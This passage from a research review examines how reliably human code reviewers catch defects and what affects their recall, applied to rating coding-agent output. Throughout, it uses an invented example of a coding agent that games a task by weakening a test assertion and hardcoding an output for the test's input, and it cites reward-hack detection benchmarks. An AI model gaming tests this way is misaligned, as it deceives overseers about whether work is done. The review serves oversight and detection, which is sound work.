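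Reviewers in this experiment found 48% of the planted bugs without being told what to look for. The uninstructed reviewers in *Less is More* found only 12% of the vulnerabilities. The two experiments used different code and different people, so the gap could have several causes. One plausible explanation is that reviewers look for wrong results by habit but for security problems only when asked. If so, instructions would help most with defects that reviewers don't normally look for, which may well include vulnerabilities.

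The 48% is also close to the 47% that students reported in the Spanish reading experiments. It may be somewhat high for ordinary reviewers, because Fregnan and colleagues excluded people who left no remarks and spent less than ten minutes on the task. An organisation that pays raters by the piece would have to exclude such people itself, or its average recall would include them.

### Defects that span several places

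Reviewers can find some defects only by connecting code from different parts of a change. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) studied whether finding these defects depends on working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind during a task. According to Fregnan and colleagues, reviewers with more working memory were more effective at finding them, but working memory was only weakly associated with finding other defects.

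Researchers cannot randomly assign people a better memory, so this result shows an association and might partly reflect other differences between the reviewers. They can more easily control the order in which reviewers see the parts of a change. Baum and his colleagues had earlier proposed that review tools should place related parts next to each other, such as a method and a call to it, so that the reader has less to remember while moving between files.

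A hardcoded output can be scattered in this sense. In the invented `median` task, the condition `s == [1, 2, 3, 10]` looks odd by itself, but a condition that checks only whether the list has four elements could pass as a genuine special case. To notice the hardcoding, a rater would have to remember that the failing test also uses four elements. With a tool that shows each new condition beside the test inputs that satisfy it, the rater would not have to remember this.

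### One large change or two smaller ones

Developers often complain about changes that mix unrelated tasks. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, di Biase and colleagues (2019) tested whether splitting such changes helps reviewers. Their 28 participants were professional developers, doctoral students and master's students. They first added three features to JPacman, a Java game of about 3,000 lines, to learn the code. They then reviewed a change of about 100 lines in seven files that gave one of the game's enemies a new behaviour and moved some existing code into a shared parent class. Fourteen participants received both parts in one pull request, and the other fourteen received each part in its own pull request.

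The change contained three planted defects, so each group of 14 people could report up to 42. The group with the single pull request reported 20 (48%) and the group with two reported 17 (40%). This difference was not significant (p = 0.6), and with groups this small, the experiment could have missed a substantial effect in either direction. Both groups took about 14 minutes on average.

The number of wrongly reported issues did differ, with six from reviewers of the single pull request and one from reviewers of the separate pull requests (p = 0.03). One participant claimed that a variable was never used, although it controlled how often a loop ran and a comment in the code explained this. Another thought that only one class used a certain method, when other classes used it too.

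Recordings of the participants' screens showed that reviewers who moved directly from the purpose of the change to its correctness, without looking at related code, found eight of the defects in the single pull request but also made three of the six false reports. Di Biase and colleagues suspect that the lack of context caused these errors. If they are right, a rating tool that shows only the diff may increase false reports, because raters can't check how the rest of the project uses the changed code.

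Seven false reports are too few for a firm conclusion, especially as the researchers compared several outcomes and did not correct for the number of tests. Like Macdonald and Miller's counts, these counts give no false-alarm rate for defect-free changes.

Both groups read the same 100 lines in total, so the experiment tests the separation of tasks and cannot show what happens when a change grows from 100 lines to 1,000. Di Biase and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli in which reviewers performed significantly better on small changes than on longer, more complex ones. Company records show the same pattern across a much wider range of sizes, but nobody assigned those sizes at random.

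### Complex code and labels that say who wrote it

Length and complexity usually increase together, so researchers have to vary complexity deliberately to measure its effect. Singh and colleagues (2026) did this with 385 participants in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*. Each participant reviewed a change and also decided whether to accept a proposed revision, a small edit written in response to a reviewer's comment. The surrounding code was either simple or complex, and a label attributed the revision to a human or an AI. Some of the revisions were incorrect.

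Accepting an incorrect revision corresponds to missing a defect, and rejecting a correct one to a false alarm. Participants accepted incorrect revisions significantly more often when the code was complex (p < .05). Singh and colleagues had predicted this because they expected that, when code is hard to follow, people would rely on quick judgements and whatever suggestion was available. The result is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it.

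*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how reviewers assess pull requests written by AI, points out that Singh and colleagues examined decisions about individual revisions. Unlike reviewers in a normal review, the participants already knew which lines they had to judge, so they could not miss the error merely because they had never opened the file. A rater who has found a suspicious condition in an agent's code is in a similar position, and complex surrounding code might still lead them to accept the condition.

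The human and AI labels had no statistically supported effect on the decisions, and the effect of complexity did not clearly depend on them. Two other experiments from 2026 measured different outcomes and found broadly similar results. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), each participant reviewed code by four authors, two of whom had used AI according to the commit message, and then rated the authors' abilities. Seniority biased the reviews, but disclosure of AI use did not. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) planted faults in four Python files of about 77 lines each and tracked reviewers' eye movements. Comments in some versions attributed passages to a fictional AI tool. This label affected reading time more than scrutiny.

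Believing that an agent wrote the code is therefore unlikely to make raters much more vigilant. But these experiments changed only the label on identical code, so they can't show whether real agent code is harder to review. An agent might write more code than a person would, or explain an incorrect change more persuasively, and either could affect recall even if the label doesn't.

### Comments from colleagues and machines

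Reviewers often see earlier comments on a change. These might help them, but a comment about one bug could also lead them to look only for similar bugs. Spadini and colleagues (2020) tested this by showing some participants an existing comment that identified a bug. Fregnan and colleagues report that these participants did not overlook other kinds of bugs, contrary to what Spadini and colleagues expected. Instead, the comment reminded them to look for bugs they would not usually consider.

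This makes it less likely that a warning about one exploit would make raters miss others. A comment about a skipped test might remind a rater to check the other tests. But the evidence is indirect, because a comment on one bug leaves the reviewer's task unchanged, while an instruction to look for one class of exploit narrows it.

An automated review is a larger intervention because it can comment on the whole change before a person has read any of it. It may point out a defect that the reviewer would have missed, but it may also lead the reviewer to check only the places it mentions. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 29 professional developers reviewed programs with and without an automatically generated review. The experiment measured how well they identified issues, how long they spent and how confident they were in their feedback.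 Measuring confidence separately from detection matters because an aid that only makes reviewers more confident could leave recall unchanged while making the results look more reliable.

*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) ran nine pull requests through three AI review systems, which differed in components such as a recommendation, written feedback and a detailed explanation. Each participant saw three pull requests per system, one at each level of difficulty. Trust can raise or lower recall. A rater who trusts a correct automatic warning will report more exploits, but a rater who trusts an automatic approval may miss an exploit that they would have found alone.

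### Which conditions matter most

The table compares the randomised results with a recall figure for both groups. The intervals for single defects use Newcombe's method for the difference between two proportions, applied to the published counts. The interval for the split change uses the published means and standard deviations.

| Condition changed | Defect | Recall before and after the change | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
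|---|---|---|---|
| Security instruction added | Logged password | 3% → 46% | +43 (+24 to +58) |
| Security instruction added | Weak algorithm | 21% → 61% | +40 (+17 to +57) |
| File last instead of first | Discount bug | 61% → 36% | −25 (−41 to −6) |
| File last instead of first | Missing `break` | 52% → 43% | −9 (−27 to +10) |
| Short checklist added to instruction | Weak algorithm | 61% → 68% | +7 (−13 to +27) |
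| Short checklist added to instruction | Logged password | 46% → 46% | 0 (−21 to +21) |
| One pull request split into two | All three planted defects | 48% → 40% | −7 (−26 to +12) |

The instruction had the largest effect and has the best evidence. Its effect was similar for two quite different vulnerabilities, and even an effect at the lower limits of the intervals would matter in practice. File position comes second, with one clear result and one uncertain result in the same direction. Its effect is also easy to correct, since a rating tool can show test files first.

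The effect of complexity is harder to estimate. Singh and colleagues had the largest sample, and random assignment makes their result credible, but a p-value below .05 indicates only that chance is an unlikely explanation, not how many more incorrect revisions people accepted. The benefit of warning reviewers that a vulnerability exists is less certain, because Braz and colleagues compared the same people before and after the warning.

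The intervals for checklists and split changes include both moderate harm and moderate benefit. An organisation could reasonably use either for other reasons, such as consistent records or fewer false reports, but should not count on higher recall.

The intervals reflect chance differences between groups of reviewers but not differences between defects. Each row describes one artificial change, and the three experiments in the table used only seven planted defects in total. Basili and Selby's code readers found between 17% and 71% of the faults depending on the type, so another vulnerability or another pair of bugs might have produced quite different effects. Adding participants would not solve this problem. To measure how an instruction affects raters of agent code, researchers would need to plant many different test edits and hardcoded outputs, mix them with sound changes, and tell only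 half of the raters what to look for.

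## What reviewers find when the changed file is a test

The recall figures so far come mainly from defects in production code. Reviewers who skip test files can't catch edits to them, however good they are at finding bugs elsewhere.

### How often test files draw comments

*When Testing Meets Code Review* (Spadini, Aniche and colleagues, 2018) examined code reviews from three open-source projects, Eclipse, OpenStack and Qt. All three used Gerrit, which requires a review before a change enters the main code. The study included only reviews with fewer than 50 files, at least one human reviewer besides the author, and at least one comment, and it counted the files that had received a comment. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the count for six projects on GitHub, where each project decides whether to require reviews.

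| Files in the change | Platform | Production files with a comment | Test files with a comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production and test files | Gerrit | 43% | 29% |
| Production and test files | GitHub | 36% | 27% |
| Only one kind | Gerrit | 44% | 48% |
| Only one kind | GitHub | 39% | 38% |

On Gerrit, the odds of a comment were 1.90 times as high for a production file as for a test file in the same change. In terms of probability, the test file was about a third less likely to receive one. The gap disappeared when a change contained only tests, so reviewers are evidently willing to discuss tests but seem to neglect them when they must also spend time on production code.

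Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, because a reviewer who studied a sound test and had no objection leaves the same record as one who never opened the file. Tests might also need fewer comments because they have fewer defects. Spadini and colleagues checked this with a statistical model of which files contained defects, and whether a file was a test was the least informative of nine predictors. However, they identified defects from the messages attached to later fixes, and a test that checks too little rarely fails, so nobody may ever report the defect.

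The averages also combine projects that differ widely. In Visual Studio Code's whole history, Sun and colleagues found 236 comments on test files among 24,796 reviewer comments, or about 1%. In TensorFlow, test files were slightly more likely than production files to draw a comment.

The pandas and Spark projects reviewed fewer of their test files after adopting GitHub Actions, which can run tests automatically on every pull request. Sun and colleagues suspect that reviewers began to trust tests that passed. The evidence is limited because most of the other projects already had so little test review that a decline would be hard to detect, and something else may have changed in pandas and Spark at about the same time.

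### What reviewers say about tests

Spadini and colleagues classified 600 comments on test files. Suggested improvements made up 35%, questions about what the code did 32%, and defects 9%. About 30 comments concerned which cases the tests covered, and roughly 20 concerned assertions, the lines that compare a result with the expected value. Some of the comments on assertions were only about readability. For example, one reviewer wanted a more specific assertion so that a failure would be easier to understand. Sun and colleagues classified 770 comments on GitHub. Defects made up 5.5% and improvements 54.8%.

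These percentages describe what reviewers wrote, and nobody knows how many faulty assertions they overlooked. Interviews with 12 developers suggest how this could happen. Five told Spadini and colleagues that they sometimes don't look at the test files because it is enough that the files are there. One added, "maybe we trust too much sometimes". Another developer expected his manager to call him about a bug in production, but not about a bug in a test.

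Developers who do read the tests often lack context because their review tools show only the changed files and don't place a test beside the code it tests. Two of the 12 developers therefore open the change in their own programming environment, where they can follow a call from the test to the function.

### An experiment on reading tests first

*Test-Driven Code Review* (Spadini, Palomba and colleagues, 2019) measured what reviewers find in test files and whether they find more when they read the tests first. In this online experiment, 93 people completed 154 reviews. Most of the participants were professional developers, and 77 had at least two years of professional experience.

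The two changes came from JPacman, the Java game that di Biase and colleagues also used. One added a feature and its tests, and the other reorganised production code and added a test. The researchers planted bugs, such as a wrong boundary check, and maintainability issues, such as a misleading variable name. The paper lists nine bugs in one place but accounts for only seven in another.

For each review, the software randomly chose whether to show the tests first, the production code first, or only the production code. Participants who were shown both had to review both and could switch between them as often as they liked. The software reminded everyone to look for bugs and maintainability issues, and nobody had a time limit. A remark counted only if it was in the right place and correctly identified the problem.

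| What the reviewer saw | Bugs found in production code | Maintainability issues found in production code | Bugs found in test code | Maintainability issues found in test code | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests first | 28% | 8% | 40% | 18% | 7 min 11 s |
| Production code first | 33% | 21% | 17% | 13% | 6 min 27 s |
| Production code only | 28% | 18% | – | – | 5 min 29 s |

Reviewers who read the tests first found 40% of the bugs in test code, compared with 17% for those who read the production code first. The difference remained significant after the researchers accounted for review time, experience and which change a participant reviewed. In their regression, the test-first group's odds of finding a test bug were 3.25 times those of the production-first group, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 8.1 calculated from the published standard error. (The paper's text gives 3.49, which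 doesn't match the coefficient in its own table.) If the production-first group finds 17% of test bugs, that interval corresponds to 21% to 62% for the test-first group, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

The choice of change affected detection even more than the order did. The odds of finding a test bug were about seven times as high in one change as in the other, so neither 17% nor 40% is a general recall rate for test code.

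Some participants in the production-first group may never have pressed the button to see the tests. Spadini and colleagues could not ensure that everyone used it correctly, although an analysis restricted to the code on display gave very similar results. The low figure may combine people who read the tests carelessly with people who did not read them, and both would miss a test edit.

Reviewers found more test bugs but fewer maintainability issues in production code, where recall for those issues fell from 21% to 8%. The difference in total time was not significant. Recall for production bugs showed no significant change, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest loss. This is probably a good trade for a rater looking for exploits, since overlooking a bad variable name does less harm than overlooking a test edit.

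Reviewers who saw the tests first still missed 60% of the bugs in them. They knew to look for bugs, and the researchers had planted more than a change of that size would normally contain.

### Why most developers start with production code

Spadini and colleagues also interviewed nine participants and surveyed 103 other developers. Of the survey respondents, 18% always or almost always started reviews with the tests, 42% sometimes did, and 40% never or almost never did. The survey excluded people who said they did not review test files, so it probably overstates how much attention tests receive.

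Many respondents considered tests less important and wanted to see the "real change" first. Some expected to become careless as a review went on and preferred to be careless with the tests. Others said they read the production code first because poor tests are hard to understand without it.

Thirteen respondents argued that production code should determine the tests, so a reviewer has to understand the code before judging whether the tests are adequate. This is a reasonable way to look for missing cases, but it suits test edits less well, because the old test already records what the code was supposed to do and a reviewer can compare the two versions before reading the function.

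Fifteen respondents said they simply review files in the order their tool lists them. The file-position experiment found that bugs in the last file can be harder to catch.

Six respondents started with production files when they knew the code well and with tests when they did not. Raters often work on unfamiliar projects, so by this reasoning they should start with the tests. Eighteen respondents valued tests as a short overview of what the production code should do.

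### Bugs, missing cases and weakened checks

A reviewer could notice three kinds of problem in the test file for `median`. The test might contain a bug, such as an expected value of 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 10. It might lack a case, such as a list with one element. Or someone might have deliberately weakened a working check, as the agent did when it replaced the exact value 2.5 with a range.

The 2019 experiment measured the share of bugs in tests that reviewers found. The 2018 records show how often reviewers comment on bugs and missing cases, but not how many they overlook. Neither study measured how often reviewers notice deliberate weakening of tests, and the detection rate for ordinary test bugs could underestimate or overestimate that.

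A weakened check may be easier to see because the diff shows the old assertion next to the new one. One developer told Spadini and colleagues that a changed line makes him ask why a comparison now points the other way, whereas with added code he has to work out everything that is going on. Most of the test code he reviews is new, however. A weakened check can also look correct, because the correct version of `median` passes the looser test. A reviewer who only asks whether the test accepts the right answer will approve it, so the reviewer also has to ask which wrong answers it now accepts.

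No published experiment appears to have measured what share of deliberately weakened tests human reviewers catch. The closest evidence comes from datasets of agent exploits, where people checked labels or confirmed suspicions:

- The annotator for *hacktrace* agreed with 97.0% of the existing labels on whether a shortcut was present. This supports the labels, but the annotator had help from a language model and was specifically looking for shortcuts.
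- The engineers who annotated trajectories for *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* rated the difficulty of detection at 2.5 out of 5 on average, based on how long it took them. That average covers many kinds of exploit besides test edits. Human annotations also served as the correct answers, so the ratings can't reveal exploits that every annotator missed.
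- In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for exploits by coding agents, software flags every edit to the test files and a person then reviews the flagged cases. The researchers spot-checked some unflagged solutions, but nobody had to find the edits unaided.

Flagging every test edit works in *EvilGenie* because its agents have no good reason to change the tests, but in ordinary development agents often have one. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports that four coding agents edited test files in 445 of 504 work steps (88%), because the tasks asked for new tests. A narrower screen checked for assertions removed from an existing test file, new skip markers, and code that passed the agent's tests but failed the original ones.

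Separating new tests from altered ones could also save a rater time. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compared pull requests written with and without agents in the same repositories. Those written with agents added tests more often but modified or deleted existing tests less often. A rater who checks altered tests first would therefore set aside many harmless additions, although a new test can also be too weak.

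### What a reader would see of the loosened `median` test

The invented task was to fix a function, but the test edit changes only the test file. A reviewer who wants to start with production code will find none in the diff, which is suspicious. The review records also suggest that reviewers give tests their fair share of attention when a change contains only tests.

The exploit is harder to notice if the agent also tidies up the function:

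```diff
 def median(values):
     s = sorted(values)
-    return s[len(s) // 2]
+    mid = len(s) // 2
+    return s[mid]
```

This edit names the middle position but doesn't change the result, so the function still returns 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 10. A reader who opens this file first sees neat code that appears to address the task. Unless they try a list of even length, they may reach the test believing the bug is fixed. The new tolerance of 0.5 then looks like an ordinary allowance for rounding.

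A reviewer who opens the test first sees that the expected value was exactly 2.5 and that 3 is now acceptable. They can ask why before they see the tidier function and feel reassured, and they have a specific input to try when they reach that function.

Reading order helps less with the hardcoded output, because the agent leaves the test file unchanged and the diff doesn't show that the list in the new condition comes from a test.

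## Company records on reading speed, review size and number of reviewers

A company that reviews its own product, unlike an experimenter who plants defects, has no complete list of its defects. But its records cover months or years of real work, changes far longer than a volunteer would read for an experiment, and reviewers who know the product. Familiar advice about code review, such as never reading more than 400 lines at once, comes from such records.

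Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) studied inspections at Lucent Technologies, a maker of telephone equipment, in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*. They considered three substitutes for knowing the total number of defects in the code. The first was defect density, the number of defects found per thousand lines, on the assumption that all code had started out equally faulty. This figure was always available but inaccurate. The second was to count the defects that turned up later, in testing and use. This would be more accurate, but the count would arrive long after the project had ended, some defects would never turn up, and it might be hard to tell old mistakes from changes that customers had since requested. The third was to estimate the total from the overlap between different reviewers' findings.

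The advice about review size and speed is based largely on defect density, the number of defects found per thousand lines. Density is a poor guide to recall, the share of existing defects that reviewers find. A review that finds ten defects per thousand lines could have found all of them if the code was carefully written, or only a fifth if it was carelessly written and contained fifty.

### The Cisco study

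In 2006, SmartBear, which sells code review software, finished a study at Cisco Systems. For ten months, 50 developers on three continents reviewed every change to a conferencing product before it entered the shared code, according to AgileConnection's summary, *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*. SmartBear's tool recorded the number of lines, the hours spent and the defects logged. The data cover about 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines.

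Reviewers found far fewer defects per line once a review exceeded 200 lines, and fewer when they read fast. SmartBear therefore recommended reviewing 200 lines at a time if possible and never more than 400, at no more than 400 to 500 lines an hour, for no longer than 60 to 90 minutes. It concluded that a person who covers more than 1,000 lines an hour is probably not looking at the code at all.

The totals work out to an average of 1,280 lines per review, more than three times the recommended maximum. A few very large changes could account for much of this, or the tool may have counted whole files when only part of each had changed. In either case, the longest reviews could include many lines with few defects to find.

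The three quantities that the tool recorded can't establish the often-repeated claim that a review within these limits finds 70% to 90% of the defects. That figure is a recall rate, so calculating it requires the total number of defects, including those that reviewers missed. AgileConnection gives no such percentage and describes no count of missed defects. SmartBear instead uses defect density to measure effectiveness, reasoning that if two people review the same code, the one who finds more defects has done better. This is true for the same code, but SmartBear's graphs compare reviews of different code.

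### Why density falls when changes get longer

Suppose that reviewers log six defects in every review, whatever its length. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Lines reviewed | Defects found | Defects found per thousand lines | Recall if every change contains 10 defects | Recall if every thousand lines contain 50 defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6 | 30 | 60% | 60% |
| 400 | 6 | 15 | 60% | 30% |
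| 800 | 6 | 7.5 | 60% | 15% |

The density halves each time the length doubles, because the same six defects are divided by more lines. Density alone cannot show whether reviewers find a smaller share of the defects in longer changes, or why. If long changes consist mostly of routine edits, such as renaming a function everywhere it appears, they may contain no more defects than short ones, and the reviewers do equally well at every length. If defects are spread evenly through all code, recall falls steeply as changes get longer. This could happen even if the reviewers' attention does not fade, because six defects may be all they can find and write up in the time they have.

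The graph of speed has a similar problem, because a steady hourly rate of defects would by itself make density fall as speed rises. AgileConnection reports that reviewers found about 15 defects an hour, and more only when the change had fewer than 150 lines. At that rate, someone who reads 200 lines an hour finds 75 defects per thousand lines, someone who reads 500 finds 30, and someone who reads 1,000 finds 15. In a blog post on the study, Conley quotes its finding that density was below average in 87% of reviews faster than 450 lines an hour, and a steady rate would produce a pattern like that. Conley was bothered by the steady rate, since one would expect it to depend on the quality of the code and the reviewer's experience.

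Fast reading could still be harmful. If all the code is equally faulty, a reviewer who finds 15 defects an hour while reading fast misses more than one who finds 15 an hour while reading slowly. But reviewers choose their own speed, and they may hurry through simple code because there is little wrong with it. Finding defects also slows them down. In *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, a second analysis of the Lucent inspections, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) point out that long preparation can result from finding many defects as well as cause it. They therefore left preparation time out of their statistical model. Its correlation with the number of defects found was only 0.26.

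SmartBear interpreted low defect density in two opposite ways. For long changes, it took low density as a sign that reviewers had been ineffective. In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, the author had annotated the change beforehand, and reviewers found barely any defects. They might have been ineffective here too, perhaps because they only checked what the notes mentioned. SmartBear checked this by reading a random sample of 300 annotated reviews. Reviewers often disputed the notes or raised questions about other parts of the code, so SmartBear concluded that the authors had found their own mistakes while writing the notes.

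Reading the reviews was a sensible check and is decent evidence that the reviewers were thinking for themselves, but it can't measure how many defects they missed. The same doubt applies when a coding agent writes a fluent summary of its change. A rater who finds nothing wrong may have received good code or may only have confirmed that the summary matches the diff.

### Records that include the defects that escaped

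Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, had better data on speed. They analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, written under the Personal Software Process, a training method in which developers review their own work and log each defect. Because the logs include defects that the review missed and a later step, such as testing, found, researchers can calculate what share of the recorded defects the review removed.

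Reviews at 200 lines an hour or less found nearly two-thirds of the defects in designs and more than half of those in code. Speed significantly affected this share even after Kemerer and Paulk accounted for the developers' ability and other features of the process. The developers chose their own speed, so the effect could partly reflect differences between programs that the model did not capture. It is still stronger evidence than a graph of defect density, because the share found isn't automatically low for a program with few defects.

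The threshold of 200 lines an hour is at most half of SmartBear's upper limit, and reviewing a 500-line diff within it would take at least two and a half hours. The professionals in Basili and Selby's experiment read more slowly, at about 80 lines an hour, and found about 60% of the faults. Their results are broadly compatible with those from the training course, although the people in the course were reading their own programs. An author knows what each line was supposed to do but may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the defect.

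Two features of the logs make the share hard to transfer to agent code. First, the logs omit defects that nobody noticed. If a review caught six of ten logged defects, the share is 60%, but if two more went unnoticed, recall would be 50%. Second, the logs define a defect broadly. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, quote a guide to the method that counts a defect every time the programmer changes the program. They add that studies of uncompiled code have found many syntax errors. An agent's change that has passed its tests will contain few of those, so a rater has fewer easy defects to find.

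*Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016) reports that design reviews in the same kind of course caught a smaller share, 53%, of the defects that developers had introduced during design. Kemerer and Paulk's figure of two-thirds is for reviews at the recommended speed, which may explain the difference.

### One, two or four reviewers

The Lucent study used random assignment on a live project, which is rare in company records. For 18 months, Porter and colleagues followed a team writing a compiler for telephone-switch software. The team inspected its new C++ code in units of about 300 lines. For each of 88 inspections, the researchers drew one, two or four reviewers at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers. They also randomly chose whether one or two separate teams would inspect the unit and, if two, whether the author had to fix the defects the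 first team found before the second team began.

Each reviewer read the code alone and then met the author and any other members of the team. One of the researchers attended 125 of the 130 meetings. After the repairs, the researchers used the author's records and interviews to decide which reported issues were true defects, meaning issues that required the author to change how the program worked.

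Two reviewers found as many defects per thousand lines of code as four did, and one reviewer found fewer. Adding a second pair of reviewers to the same unit did not significantly increase the number found. Two people working in separate sessions did about as well as two who met as one team. Repairing defects between sessions made no clear difference either, although only nine inspections included such repairs. The company had usually assigned four reviewers, so the result suggested that it could save a good deal of work by using two.

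The evidence against lone reviewers is weaker than the evidence on two and four reviewers. Only seven inspections used a single reviewer in a single session, because the team dropped this arrangement after the first few months. Inspections in those months generally found more defects than later ones, which should have helped the lone reviewers in a comparison of defect counts. However, one of the two reviewers whose presence affected results most never worked alone, so the outcome may depend partly on who was assigned.

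It is also puzzling that four reviewers did no better than two. Each person in the larger teams found about as many defects while preparing as each person in the two-person teams, and teammates seldom found the same ones, so the larger teams' combined lists should have been about twice as long. Porter and colleagues suggest that some of this advantage was lost in the meetings. Larger teams dismissed more of the issues that members had raised, possibly including true defects, and did not discover more new ones there. Raters who submit separate verdicts would not lose findings this way, so the result is weak evidence about how many such raters an organisation needs.

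The researchers simulated the experiment beforehand and expected to detect fairly small differences with as few as five inspections per arrangement, though this depended heavily on how much the number of defects varied between units. The actual results varied widely, so they ran a second analysis.

### People and code mattered more than the procedure

In that analysis, Porter and colleagues tried to explain why some inspections found many defects and others almost none. Four factors explained about half of the variation: the length of the code, the part of the compiler it belonged to, and whether each of two particular reviewers took part. Once the model included these factors, it showed no detectable effect from the number of reviewers per team (p = 0.6), the number of teams (p = 0.5) or repairs between sessions (p = 0.2).

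Of the 30 inspections with one-person teams, 23 used two such teams, so two people had read the code. The result for team size therefore doesn't mean that one person is enough.

Reviewers failed to find defects for different reasons. Two of the 11 raised few issues, while two others raised many that were dismissed in meetings. Another two reported many valid issues, but most concerned style or maintenance. More reading time might help someone who reports little, but it would probably do less for someone who mostly notices style.

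The model predicts the number of defects found, so it can't distinguish good reviewing from bad code. For example, inspections of the compiler's symbol table found the fewest defects. One developer wrote 17 of its 19 units and may have made few mistakes, but the symbol table may also have been easy to write, or its defects may have been hard to see. The stage of the project may also explain the difference, because the team wrote different parts at different times. The evidence for choosing reviewers carefully is stronger because the researchers selected them at random, but nobody knows what the two influential reviewers did differently.

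### Estimating the defects that everyone missed

Capture-recapture is a method for estimating a total that nobody can count. To estimate a fish population, for example, biologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. In code review, one reviewer's findings serve as the marked fish and another's as the second catch.

If reviewer A finds 12 defects, reviewer B finds 10, and 6 of these are the same, the calculation is:

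estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

B found 6 of A's 12 defects, or half. If B also found half of all the defects, there were 20 in total, because B found 10. A's recall is then 60% (12 of 20) and B's is 50%. Together they found 16 different defects, or 80%, and missed 4. The earlier calculation of recall from the overlap between two NASA developers' findings uses the same logic.

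The calculation assumes that A is no more likely to find a defect because B found it. In practice, some defects are harder for everyone to find than others. Suppose the code contains another ten defects that neither reviewer would ever notice. The counts of 12, 10 and 6 do not change, so the estimate is still 20, but the true total is 30. A's recall is then 40%, B's is 33%, and together they found 53%. Smaller differences in difficulty also make the estimated recall too high, so the recall calculated from the NASA overlap was probably too high.

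The estimate can also be too high. If A concentrates on error handling and B on calculations, they will share few findings even if both are thorough in their own area. The situation at Lucent was closer to this. Porter and colleagues tried capture-recapture and rejected it because reviewers often had no findings in common. This happened in at least half of the inspections by teams of two or four, and the formula gives no answer when the overlap is zero. Small numbers make the estimate unstable even when there is some overlap. If A finds three defects and B finds two, the estimated total is six if they share one defect and three if they share two.

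Two raters could apply the method to a batch of agent changes, but it would undercount exploits that are hard to spot. Both raters will probably notice a deleted test, and both may accept a plausible condition that matches only the test's input. If both find every deleted test and nothing else, the formula will give an estimate of zero missed exploits. Planting known exploits in the batch would reveal some of what the estimate leaves out.

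### What reviewers mostly report

Any count of findings also depends on what the reviewers regard as a defect. Mäntylä and Lassenius classified 388 findings from nine reviews they observed at a company with about 100 software developers, and 371 findings from 23 reviews by students. About 75% of the findings did not affect what the program visibly does. They were problems such as unclear names, missing comments, duplicated code and functions in the wrong place, which make software harder to understand or change later.

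Functional defects, which can make the program fail, were about 20% of the findings at the company and 13% among the students. The rest were false positives. Both groups had tested the code before the review, which had already removed some functional defects, as it would in an agent's change that passes its tests. The researchers counted a finding as functional when they could not tell its class and could not ask the code's author, so the true shares may be slightly lower.

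The Lucent inspections produced a similar mixture. Of the issues recorded at meetings, 18% were true defects, 60% concerned style or maintenance and 22% were false positives. In the lists that reviewers made while reading alone, only 13% of the issues were true defects, and Porter and colleagues estimate that about half were false positives. These percentages describe individual issues, so they do not give a false-alarm rate.

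How a defect is defined can change defect density severalfold. Lucent's inspections found a median of 12 true defects per thousand lines, whereas AgileConnection suggests expecting at least 50 in new code. If Lucent's inspections also found 60 maintenance issues for every 18 true defects, those 12 defects came with about 40 maintenance issues, for a total of about 52 per thousand lines. Reviewers at the two companies could therefore have been equally thorough despite the different figures.

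These percentages suggest that people spend much of a review on readability and design, though none of them measures recall. A rater could write a useful comment about a variable name and still miss an agent's exploit.

Test edits fit poorly into the classification. Mäntylä and Lassenius define a functional defect as one that could cause a failure when the code runs. A hardcoded output clearly qualifies, but a loosened assertion does not change the program, so a company that tracks only functional defects might never record one.

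### Security defects that reviewers caught and missed

Researchers can learn something about missed defects without knowing the total number of defects by comparing reviews that caught a defect with reviews that missed one. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) made this comparison for Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system. Its case-control design comes from medicine, where such studies compare people who have a disease with people who don't.

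To find reviews in which someone had identified a security defect, the researchers searched about 405,000 reviews for comments containing any of 105 security-related words. They read the likely candidates and confirmed 516. To find reviews in which the reviewers had approved a vulnerable change, they started from security bugs that developers had later fixed and traced the faulty lines back to the changes that introduced them. This led to 374 reviews.

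The table shows some of the largest differences between types of defect.

| Type of security defect | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a dangerous function | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to shut down or release a resource properly | 71 | 4 |
| Faulty synchronisation | 109 | 13 |
| Incorrect calculation | 65 | 17 |
| Faulty input validation | 9 | 72 |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 |
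| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |

The researchers collected the two groups of security defects in different ways, so the ratio between them depends on how well each search worked. The keyword search would miss a catch that the reviewer described in unusual words, and the bug records leave out vulnerabilities that nobody has discovered. The column totals therefore don't show that reviewers caught 58% of security defects.

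Comparisons between defect types are more informative, though the searches may distort them too. The keywords included the names of several dangerous functions, which made it easy to find cases where reviewers caught one. A dangerous function that reviewers missed might appear in the bug records under the damage it caused, such as a buffer overflow. The count of 53 caught and 0 missed therefore probably overstates how reliably reviewers catch dangerous functions.

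Paul and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much code a reviewer has to understand. A reviewer can see from a few lines that a program opens a file and never closes it, but may have to follow a resource through several functions to see that the program uses it after releasing it. Many participants in the employee-holiday experiment had also overlooked missing input validation. A reviewer faces a similar difficulty when a hardcoded output matches a test in another file.

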